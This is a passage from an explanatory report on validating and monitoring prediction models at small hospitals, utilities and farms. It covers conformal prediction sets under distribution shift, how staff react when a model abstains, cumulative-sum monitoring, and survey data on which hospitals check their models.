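*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* tested prediction sets for the severity of diabetic eye damage. For one network, coverage was 90.5% on images from the source collection and 65.7% on images from another collection. Three other ways of scoring the grades gave 67% to 77% coverage on the second collection. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease. Their coverage was 80% to 98% on the original data and 21% to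 25% on a second group of patients. Choosing one of the two possible outcomes at random would have covered about half the patients.

Prediction sets sometimes grow when coverage falls, which can warn users of the problem. When *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* moved a model to images from another device, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2% and the average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested a classifier of pancreatic cancer subtypes in a second group of patients, where there was no such warning. Coverage was 84.7% whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%, and nearly every patient still got a single subtype.

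Detecting a shift in the inputs doesn't show whether prediction sets have failed. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied prediction tasks affected by COVID-19, where coverage ranged from 84% to 99.9% in validation and from 12% to 100% later. Two standard tests detected a shift in every task, including those where the sets still worked.

### Weighting the source cases

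If only the mix of inputs differs, importance weighting can adjust the source operator's threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each case by how common its inputs are at the target divided by how common they are at the source. The threshold is the lowest score such that source cases scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new case's own weight, which plays the same role as the "+ 1" in the unweighted rank.

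The weighted method was tested on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with the inputs shifted artificially. Coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with them. The researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. A real operator has to estimate them from unlabelled records, for example with a domain classifier, and this is harder with many inputs. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) avoids estimating the likelihood ratio, which determines the weights.

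The source data must also contain every kind of case found locally, and the same inputs must carry the same risk at both sites. The second condition fails on Farm B from the earlier example, where infection seldom raises conductivity. With a threshold set from source records, coverage is 78% on Farm B, compared with 93.5% on Farm A. Weighting can't correct this because the inputs on both farms already match the source.

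Weighting also makes a sample less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With the earlier weights of 3 for older patients and 0.5 for younger ones, a thousand source patients have an effective sample size of about 500. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) adds that the weighted guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples. An operator that wants assurance of 90% coverage with its own sample has to set its target above 90%.

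When the outcome rate differs at the new site, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends weighting the calibration cases to match the local mix of outcomes. This requires only a count of outcomes from the site's past records, but it assumes label shift.

### How many local cases a threshold needs

Setting thresholds with local outcomes avoids these assumptions. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* set new thresholds with 1,000 images from an outside collection and got 90.2% coverage on another 1,000. Small operators have fewer cases, and for a 90% target they need at least nine. With eight, the threshold would be the score at rank 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to nine. There is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every outcome. With nine cases, the threshold is the highest score, so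 one odd case can determine it.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. If no scores are tied, the true coverage follows a beta distribution, which gives the figures below.

| Local cases | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of true coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9.0 points | 23% |
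| 20 | 19 | 6.3 points | 18% |
| 50 | 46 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 200 | 181 | 2.1 points | 2% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.9 points | Almost none |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues found the same pattern with images of colon tissue (*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, 2025). When each calibration sample had 10 images, 19% of the samples gave coverage below 85%. They warn that the usual claim, that the guarantee holds for a calibration sample of any size, can mislead a clinic that calibrates only once.

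Small samples can also make prediction sets too conservative. With 37 local cases, the pancreatic cancer system reached 97.3% coverage against a target of 90%, but it abstained for half the patients.

An operator needs even more cases to be confident in its own threshold. The formula in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* requires at least 42 local cases of each of two outcomes to be 95% sure of 90% coverage for both. The 20-bed hospital would need about two years to see 42 septic patients. Its sepsis threshold would then be the highest of their 42 scores, so many patients without sepsis would probably get "sepsis" in their sets too.

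### Coverage within groups and within hospitals

Prediction sets can have 90% coverage overall while always missing the true outcome for the same 10% of patients. An analyst can guard against this by setting a separate threshold for each patient group, but only for a limited number of groups. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that when inputs are continuous, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input value without giving uninformative sets.

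Patients who lack a particular measurement are one group worth checking, since hospitals differ in what they record. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) used 106,488 intensive care records from 82 hospitals to predict death in hospital from the first day's data. They picked the measurement whose recording varied most between hospitals, which was either urine output or bicarbonate. They set one threshold for patients with that measurement and another for those without it, and tested both at hospitals that had supplied no other data.

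The researchers' main measure, the gap, is the larger of the two groups' distances from 90% coverage. Separate thresholds reduced the average gap for all three models, and did so again when the researchers repeated the study across six care units of another hospital. The median reduction was 1.9 percentage points. For these results, the researchers pooled the patients of all test hospitals. They also calculated the gap within each of 76 hospitals and averaged the results.

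| Model | Pooled gap, one threshold | Pooled gap, separate thresholds | Average reduction within hospitals, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.0 points | 2.1 points | 0.45 (0.06 to 0.83) |
| Boosted trees | 2.9 points | 2.6 points | −0.23 (−0.47 to 0.02) |
| Neural network | 2.9 points | 1.7 points | 0.04 (−0.23 to 0.30) |

Within hospitals, the gain shrank for two models and became a small loss for the boosted trees, though the loss could be due to chance.

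A constructed example from the same study shows how a gain can disappear. In it, two hospitals each have 100 patients with a urine measurement and 100 without.

| Patients whose set contains the true outcome | Urine output recorded | Not recorded | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
| Hospital 2 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
| Both hospitals | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 360 of 400 |

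Each hospital has one group with 80% coverage, even though every total, for both groups and both hospitals, is exactly 90%. Pooling the hospitals hides the problem because each group's low coverage at one hospital is offset by its high coverage at the other.

Cancellation accounted for most of the lost gain in the logistic regression and the neural network. The boosted trees' result came instead from pooling the hospitals, because the pooled figure for patients without a measurement mostly reflects hospitals that seldom record it. When You et al. gave each hospital the same weight among patients with and without the measurement, the boosted trees' gain became a loss.

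The test samples had 20,000 to 22,000 patients, so a hospital with 400 would have supplied about 2% of them. Coverage there could have been very poor without changing the pooled figure much. A small operator should therefore ask for coverage by group within each test site, though figures for small groups are imprecise. With 40 patients and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points.

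### Deaths among patients rated low-risk

Errors are even easier to miss when the outcome is rare, because sets that never include it can still have high coverage. The boosted trees came close to this. Their sets had 89.5% coverage overall but included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died.

You et al. then grouped the calibration cases in other ways. They divided patients into thirds by predicted risk, used a separate threshold for each outcome, or did both. A new patient's outcome is unknown, so when each outcome has its own threshold, the software compares the score for "death" with the threshold for deaths and the score for "survival" with the threshold for survivors.

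| Separate thresholds by | Overall coverage | Deaths covered | Deaths covered in the lowest-risk third | Patients given both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 90.0% | 51.2% | 0% | 8.2% |
| Outcome | 89.7% | 90.3% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Risk and outcome | 90.0% | 90.8% | 91.6% | 63.7% |

With outcome thresholds alone, the sets missed every death among the patients rated safest, even though overall coverage of deaths looked excellent. Most people who died had a higher predicted risk, so their scores determined the threshold for death. If a patient with a predicted risk of 1% dies, the score for death is 0.99, far above that threshold. Staff are also least likely to expect these deaths.

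Thresholds for each combination of risk and outcome fixed this, but they depended on only 18 to 35 low-risk deaths among more than 10,000 calibration patients. At that rate, a hospital with 400 admissions a year would need roughly ten years to collect the minimum of nine such deaths.

Recalibrating the model can also change how many deaths the sets cover. When You et al. multiplied all predicted odds by 4 and reset the thresholds for the missingness groups, coverage of deaths rose from 16.1% to 59.3%. Dividing the odds by 4 instead lowered it to 2.4%. The AUROC didn't change, and overall coverage stayed near 89.5%. An operator that updates a model's intercept should therefore reset the thresholds and recheck coverage for each outcome.

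### When a set helps

A prediction set that contains both answers to a yes-or-no question is always correct, but it rules nothing out. Its only use is to send the case to a person, as abstention does. If 63.7% of patients get this set, a predicted risk is more useful because it at least ranks them.

The remaining sets are also less reliable than 90% coverage suggests. Sets with both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors fall among the 36% of patients whose sets contain only one outcome. About 28% of those single-outcome sets must be wrong. The study's averages imply that roughly two-thirds of patients with the set "death" survived, while about 4% of those with the set "survival" died, compared with 8% to 11% of all patients. The "survival" sets were somewhat informative, but a doctor who took "death" to be 90% certain would have been badly misled.

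A prediction set can also be empty. If the threshold is 0.4, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has a score of 0.5 for both outcomes, so neither is included. With a single threshold, 4.8% of patients in the boosted-tree test got an empty set. A nurse might read an empty set as "no risk", when it means the model is especially unsure about that patient. In the white blood cell study, empty sets and sets with several cell types both go to a pathologist, which is a sensible rule for other users too.

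When there are more than two possible outcomes, a prediction set helps if it rules out the one that matters most. A utility looking for lead can skip a house whose set is "copper or plastic", provided the sets cover enough of the lead lines, but it still has to dig if the set is "lead or copper".

Numerical predictions suit small operators better, especially when outcomes arrive quickly. A hospital could collect 50 operation times much sooner than 50 cases of sepsis. The scheduler can plan around the resulting interval if it is 60 to 90 minutes, but an interval of 20 to 200 minutes would be useless for planning even if it had the same coverage.

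## How staff respond when a system declines to answer or shows doubt

A system that declines a case, or gives a prediction set that rules nothing out, leaves the decision to a person. Estimates of such a system's performance usually assume that this person does as well as someone without a system. A 2025 experiment with 259 US clinicians suggests that this assumption is only partly true.

### Withheld predictions and missed treatments

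The clinicians read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause, and chose treatments. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, a tool scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that withheld 28 of the 135 scores for the study's 45 patients. The model had got most of these 28 wrong. The table covers only those 28, with 95% intervals.

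| Measure | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56 to 75) | 56% (46 to 66) | 64% (54 to 73) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47 to 75) | 50% (36 to 65) | 55% (40 to 69) |
| Patients treated unnecessarily, among those who didn't need it | 40% (18 to 67) | 55% (28 to 79) | 41% (19 to 68) |
| Patients left untreated, among those who needed it | 31% (22 to 42) | 41% (31 to 53) | 42% (31 to 53) |

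Withholding the wrong scores prevented the unnecessary treatments they had caused, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Compared with no AI, missed diagnoses rose by 18% in relative terms and missed treatments by 35%, from 31% to 42%. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, although the intervals overlap.

Suppose a system declines to answer for 200 patients who need treatment. Clinicians would miss 62 of them according to the usual calculation, but 84 at the rate in the experiment.

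The researchers offer two main explanations. Clinicians may have read a blank as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. They may also have favoured the conditions that still had scores, because those came to mind more easily. Abstention did reduce the harm from wrong predictions in an earlier experiment on a conservation task, where people saw either all of the AI's predictions or none. A hospital could copy this by hiding all three scores whenever it has to hide one, but the 2025 study didn't test that.

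Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the rise in missed treatments. A group that did all nine cases without AI would have shown whether it did.

Abstention still helped overall. For the 107 scores that the model mostly got right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with every score shown and 83% in the group whose tool could abstain. Weighted by the number of scores, overall accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with abstention. However, the researchers chose which scores to withhold by checking the model against the right answers. A real system would withhold some correct predictions and show some wrong ones, as happened in the chest X-ray tests in Hanoi.

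The effect may be larger among people who are new to decision support. Among clinicians who had never used it, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher after a blank than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Only about 12% of the participants worked in a community hospital or private practice, so the results may not apply to small hospitals.

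### Advice after an abstention

Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 members of the public to make eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In one group, the AI twice showed only "No advice available". The researchers then measured how often people accepted its advice on the last two decisions.

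| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The fall among less confident participants could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, when it sometimes abstained. Abstention therefore seems mainly to have kept experts from losing interest.

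Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to reduced mental effort. Experts did report less effort when the AI abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. The comparison also favours abstention, because the alternative was often pointless advice. Where one group got no advice, the other group's AI recommended a different but equally good option, whatever the participant had chosen. However, the researchers found no sign that the number of disagreements explained the result.

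The AI's advice was always sound, and the researchers withheld it at random, so the study measured people's willingness to listen but not the benefit of avoiding bad advice. The results suggest that an experienced nurse and a new one at a small hospital may react to the same message in opposite ways.

### Equal accuracy, unequal trust

Staff can also ignore a prediction that deserves attention. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to estimate the probability of a urinary tract infection in six written cases, before and after seeing a test result. Some doctors got the result from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and the others got it from a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers told both groups that the test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity (the share of uninfected patients it correctly clears) of 60%.

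A dipstick result moved the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The same result from AI moved them by about 11 points, or 41% less. About a third of the doctors in the AI group barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. Stating the tool's accuracy was not enough to make doctors trust it as much as a test they knew.

Doctors who ignored the AI were more likely to mention scepticism about the tool or a lack of transparency, while those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it. Ignoring the tool was not clearly related to a doctor's age or the size of the clinic, but it was more common in clinics that used digital consultations less.

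The doctors also misjudged what a negative AI result meant. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive result from a test this accurate raises the chance to 67% and a negative one lowers it to 25%, so a negative result should change the estimate more than a positive one. Doctors allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

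In three more cases, doctors saw both results. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing. These doctors changed their estimates by almost as much as those who were told the results were independent. In one version of the test, a doctor who started at 50% should have stopped at 67% after two positive results, but counting the dipstick again would give 74%. A nurse could make the same mistake by raising a high sepsis score further because the patient has a fever, when the model had already used the fever. Listing the model's inputs on the screen might not prevent this, since telling the Danish doctors about the overlap didn't stop them from counting the dipstick twice.

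Distrust was a mistake in this experiment because the researchers had fixed the tool's accuracy, but distrust may be justified at a hospital that has just imported a model. The hospital shouldn't try to overcome that distrust with the vendor's figures. Once it has local results, it can show staff those, with the number of cases they are based on.

### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand and India

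Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, shows the problems abstention can cause when the next step is burdensome. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The system rejected photographs below a quality threshold that many clinics could not easily meet. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses often took the photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the rejection rate at 8% to 39%.

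Patients whose photograph the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. According to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the team then had eye specialists review the rejected images and the patient's records first, and refer only the patients who needed a visit.

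Later studies found the system accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines eye disease, poor vision and unusable images, so it doesn't show how many patients had to travel because their images were rejected.

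In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), specialists graded 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The system rejected 20.9% of them as unsuitable for retinopathy grading, and the specialists rejected 13.1%. Even if the system rejected every photograph that the specialists did, specialists could grade at least 37% of its rejects. This supports the Thai decision to have a specialist check rejected photographs before a patient travels. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60, compared with 14.9% for younger people, so older patients were more likely to face the extra work that follows a rejection.

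The Indian sites had a fixed procedure for rejected images. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye. If none was usable, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried again. They referred anyone who still had an unusable image of either eye. Among usable photographs, the system detected 97% of severe cases and graded the other 3% as moderate, which also led to a referral.

In the experiment with 259 clinicians, when the system gave no answer, the decision stayed open and more patients went untreated. At the Indian sites, an unusable image led to a referral, so the main downside of abstention was an unnecessary visit. A small operator has to choose which of these errors it can better tolerate. Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle adjust the quality threshold.

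### What the message should contain

The evidence supports some design choices better than others.

| Choice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold predictions that are probably wrong | Accuracy partly recovered, but missed treatments stayed high | Tested on written cases, with the right answers known |
| Explain in advance that a blank is not reassurance | Clinicians had to answer a question on this correctly before they could continue, and missed treatments still rose | Not enough by itself |
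| Repeat this beside every blank | None | Inference |
| Give the reason for abstaining | Danish doctors who ignored the AI more often complained about transparency | Inference |
| Name the next step | Thai and Indian clinics did this | Used in practice, without a comparison group |
| Show fewer messages | Self-rated experts accepted more of the later advice | Tested only with financial advice |

The reason a system declines to answer or shows doubt determines the next step, such as another measurement or a doctor's judgement. These invented messages combine the reason, the warning and the next step.

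| Site | Message to avoid | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | No prediction available | No sepsis score because there is no recent blood count. The patient may still have sepsis. Complete the paper score now and order a blood count. |
| Utility | No dig recommended | A leak is likely, but the readings fit both zone 4 and zone 7. Send the listening crew to both. |
| Farm | Reading out of range | No mastitis estimate for cow 212 because her sensor has failed. She may be infected. Check her milk by hand today. |

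Even a good message fails if staff see it too often. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which large numbers of clinical alerts led staff to accept fewer of them. In another study they cite, radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI results because weighing them took too much effort.

How often a message appears depends on the software as well as the model. If the 20-bed hospital's model declines to score 20% of its 400 admissions a year and the software shows one message for each, staff see fewer than two a week. But if patients stay five days on average and the software recalculates every score hourly, it attempts about 130 scores a day, and declining 20% of them would produce 26 messages a day. The software should therefore show a message once per patient and repeat it only if the reason changes.

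### Utility and farm staff

These experiments tested clinicians and members of the public, so applying their results to a utility or a farm is an inference. The risk that staff will misread a system's refusal to answer seems at least as great there. The leak detection system described earlier declined to recommend a dig for 29 of the 33 leaks in L-Town. A manager who took "no dig" to mean "no leak" would have left all 29 running.

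Participants in the finance study never learned whether the advice was right, but a crew finds out as soon as it digs. Crews may therefore learn faster when to trust the system, although they learn nothing about leaks that nobody looks for.

A small operator can test its own wording without waiting for rare outcomes, because it only has to record whether staff took the next step. Suppose the 20-bed hospital alternates between two messages and uses each for 40 patients over a year. If staff complete the paper score for 60% of patients with the first message and 90% with the second, the difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

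## Monitoring with few events, and who does the work

A model that passed its silent trial can still go wrong later. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one good validation isn't enough, partly because patients and measurements change over time. For example, the University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model to predict which cancer patients are likely to die and remind doctors to discuss end-of-life care with them. According to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, a routine check found that during the pandemic the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. The 20-bed hospital has far fewer patients to include in such a check.

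### What to watch first

Signals that don't need outcomes arrive soonest. The table shows roughly how long the 20-bed hospital, with 400 admissions a year, would take to detect some hypothetical changes.

| Signal | Example of a change | Time until it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fields | The blood count, normally missing for 5% of patients, stops reaching the model | Three admissions, or about three days |
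| Input values | A new laboratory machine shifts the average result by half a standard deviation | About a month |
| Alert rate | The share of patients with an alert rises from 15% to 30% | About a month |
| Abstention rate | The share of patients without a prediction rises from 20% to 40% | About a month |
| Outcomes | Sepsis is 1.5 times as common as the model predicts | Nine months to two years |

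If 5% of patients normally lack a blood count, the chance of three in a row lacking one is 1 in 8,000. The hospital admits about 33 patients a month and would expect five to have alerts, with a standard error of about two, so ten would stand out.

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) cite a hospital that had to shut down its sepsis model after the alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic. A sudden fall in alerts can be more dangerous, because staff are less likely to complain about it.

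*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The study fitted each model to a hospital's earlier records and tested it on later years. The AUROCs didn't change significantly from year to year, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed this shift, although it had no measurable effect on net benefit.

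Part of the shift may have come from record-keeping, because the labels for sepsis and delirium were diagnosis codes assigned at discharge. The label for kidney injury, where calibration stayed stable, followed clinical criteria. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company, and the two hospitals had more than 180,000 cases each, so a small site couldn't draw the same yearly calibration curves.

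### A running total of observed minus expected events

A cumulative sum chart lets a hospital use each outcome as it arrives. Every quarter, the hospital adds up its patients' predicted risks to get the expected number of cases, subtracts this from the observed number, and adds the difference to a running total. The total fluctuates around zero if the model is well calibrated and climbs if predicted risks are too low. The total's standard error is roughly the square root of the number of cases expected so far.

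Suppose the hospital's model predicts five cases a quarter.

| Quarter | Observed cases | Running total | Total in standard errors | Resetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 7 | +6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 9 | +10 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Because the hospital has checked four times, 2.2 standard errors is weaker evidence of a problem than it would be in a single test at the end of the year, where anything above 1.96 is usually considered significant. Even a perfectly calibrated model has about a 13% chance of crossing that limit, in either direction, in at least one of four quarterly checks. Old errors in the running total can also offset new ones. If the model overestimated by ten cases in its first two years, the next ten excess cases would only bring the total back to zero.

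The resetting score in the last column avoids both problems:

new score = old score + 0.405 × observed − 0.5 × expected, or 0 if the result is negative

The score is designed to detect a true risk 1.5 times the predicted one. The number 0.405 is the natural logarithm of 1.5, and 0.5 is 1.5 − 1. The score rises when the counts fit the higher risk better than the predicted one. It can't fall below zero, so good early results don't offset later errors.

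The hospital must choose a limit at which the score raises an alarm. With a limit of 3 and an update after every patient, a well-calibrated model sets off a false alarm about once per 200 expected cases. If the true risk is 1.5 times the prediction, the alarm comes after about 21 expected cases on average. For this hospital, that means one false alarm in about ten years and detection of the higher risk after about a year. A second score, designed for a lower risk than predicted, can detect overestimates.

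### How long detection takes

When the true risk is 1.5 times the predicted risk, observed events exceed the E expected events by 0.5 × E on average. The standard error of this excess is about √E, so the average excess is about 0.5 × √E standard errors. The table uses a single test at the end of each period.

| Expected events a year | Excess after one quarter | Excess after one year | Time until the average excess reaches 1.96 | Time for an 80% chance of detection |
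|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 standard errors | 3.5 | 4 months | 9 months |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 9 months | 21 months |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3 years | 7 years |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 years | 36 years |

An average excess of 1.96 gives only about a 50% chance of detection. Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If the true risk is 1.25 times the prediction, all the times in the last two columns become roughly four times as long or longer.

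At a site with five events a year, a monitoring chart with no alarms is weak evidence that the model works. If the true risk were 1.5 times the predicted risk, a test after two years would miss the difference about two times in three.

The chart can also miss an error when the model's alerts prevent events. Suppose the true risk of sepsis rises to 1.5 times the prediction, but alerts lead to early treatment that prevents a third of the cases. Observed and expected cases would then match. If the true risk had not risen, the same alerts would make the model seem to overestimate risk, and recalibrating it would lower the scores of patients who still need treatment. A site should check whether treatment has changed before it acts on a fall in events.

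The total also does not show which cases the model gets wrong. On Farm B, the chart would show an excess of almost five standard errors, but not that the model was missing most of the infected cows.

A site with 50 or more expected events a year can rely mainly on its own chart, with input checks to catch sudden faults. The 20-bed hospital can use a chart as a backup, but input checks will usually reveal problems sooner. A site with five or fewer expected events a year has to rely on input checks, case review and charts shared with other sites.

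### Case review and pooled charts

In a case review, someone reads the record of every patient who had the outcome and checks whether the model received the right inputs, whether the score rose in time and whether staff acted on it. Suppose the model caught 60% of cases in the silent trial. If its performance hasn't changed, the chance that it misses five particular cases in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Five consecutive misses are therefore a good reason to stop using it, even though five cases are too few to assess calibration.

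A single case can be enough to act on if it reveals why the model failed. If a septic patient had a low score because the laboratory had renamed a blood test and the result never reached the model, the hospital doesn't need to wait for more cases before it acts.

Pooling data helps detect faults that several sites share. Suppose ten hospitals use the same model and each expects five cases a year. If an update makes the true risk 1.5 times the prediction everywhere, a combined chart covers 50 expected cases a year, and the average excess reaches 1.96 standard errors in about four months.

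But if the fault affects only one hospital, the pooled excess is 2.5 cases a year among 50 expected. That excess would take about 31 years to reach 1.96 standard errors, compared with three years on that hospital's own chart. A group of small operators therefore needs a pooled chart for shared faults, plus input checks and case reviews at each site.

### When to pause, recalibrate or withdraw a model

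A site should write its rules before launch, before anyone has a reason to defend the model. The limits below follow from the examples above, and another site might choose different ones.

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| A required field is missing for three patients in a row, or a unit or code has changed | Pause until someone has corrected the data |
| The alert rate doubles or halves over a month without a known reason | Pause, then check the inputs and recent cases |
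| The model misses five cases in a row | Pause and look for a cause |
| The resetting score passes 3, the inputs are correct and the ranking still looks sound | Recalibrate |
| The model no longer beats the paper score, its fault has no practical remedy, or nobody is available to monitor it | Withdraw |

To pause a model, the hospital hides its scores and returns to the paper score. The model keeps running silently, which preserves the evidence needed to find the fault. Staff need to practise the paper score occasionally so that they can use it at short notice.

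By the time the resetting score passes 3, the hospital will typically have seen about 31 cases where the model expected 21. The needed intercept shift would be about 0.41 with a standard error of 0.19, just enough to justify an update under the earlier rule of two standard errors. Chance often contributes to the excess that triggers an alarm, so partial pooling is safer than applying the whole shift. The hospital should then restart the chart at zero.

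The hospital should monitor a vendor update as a new model, even if its name stays the same. The contract should require advance notice, a list of changes and a way to return to the old version. Before switching, the hospital can run both versions on 200 stored cases and compare how many patients each one flags, for example 30 with the old version and 55 with the new. This takes an afternoon and requires no outcome data. The hospital should then run the new version silently beside the old one and choose the alert threshold again.

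### Which hospitals check their models

Paige Nong and her colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 survey. According to McDill's *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (2025), about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals with higher margins and at those that had built their own models.

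The later figures from Chang and colleagues suggest that the gap is widening. These figures seem to count only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Checked accuracy, 2023 | Checked accuracy, 2024 | Monitored after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% |
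| Not critical access | 63% | 74% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 63% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 53% | 52% | 49% |

The fall among independent hospitals could easily be due to chance, since only about 170 of them in the 2024 survey used predictive AI. The rise among hospitals in larger systems is clearer. The survey had no question about how hospitals monitored their models, so a yes could mean anything from checking a monthly chart to meeting once with the vendor. Another 18% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone monitored their models.

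Small independent hospitals are also less likely to have a model. In Oklahoma State University's *Closing the AI divide* (2026), the economist Brian Whitacre says about half of rural hospitals use AI, compared with over 80% of urban ones. His preliminary results suggest that rural hospitals adopt it more often if they belong to a larger system or are doing well financially.

Federal money may change this. The Rural Health Transformation Program will distribute $50 billion over five years, and many states are spending part of their share on AI. Mississippi, for example, wants predictive models to guide emergency medics' decisions on triage, routing and treatment, and North Dakota wants AI to detect early signs of chronic disease (Zionts and Tahir, 2026, *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*).

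The programme could therefore bring models to many hospitals that can't check them. Whitacre says the programme has no guidelines on how to evaluate AI. The federal agency that runs the programme told Zionts and Tahir that it had no reporting requirements specific to AI, but was preparing a form on states' overall progress and outcomes. Many states' applications mention tracking only how widely hospitals adopt AI, but Connecticut will track how often AI-powered patient monitoring devices trigger accurate alerts. This could reveal false alarms, but it would not count the patients a device missed.

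### The case for recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that every site should test a model before using it and regularly afterwards. Good results at a few other hospitals don't show that a model will work locally, especially if its inputs reflect how a hospital operates. They say that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that result would need explaining. Local tests also include how staff respond to predictions, which differs between teams and changes over time.

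One proposal is to start with a site's historical records, then run the model silently and adjust it with the data collected. The idea comes from software engineering, where companies routinely monitor and retrain models in use. Even a small amount of local data can be valuable, according to the same proposal.

The main objection is cost. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that a small hospital may lack the expertise and budget for an independent audit. They also doubt that thousands of organisations should each repeat the same work. A hospital can rely on a state licence instead of assessing every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency licenses AI models in a similar way.

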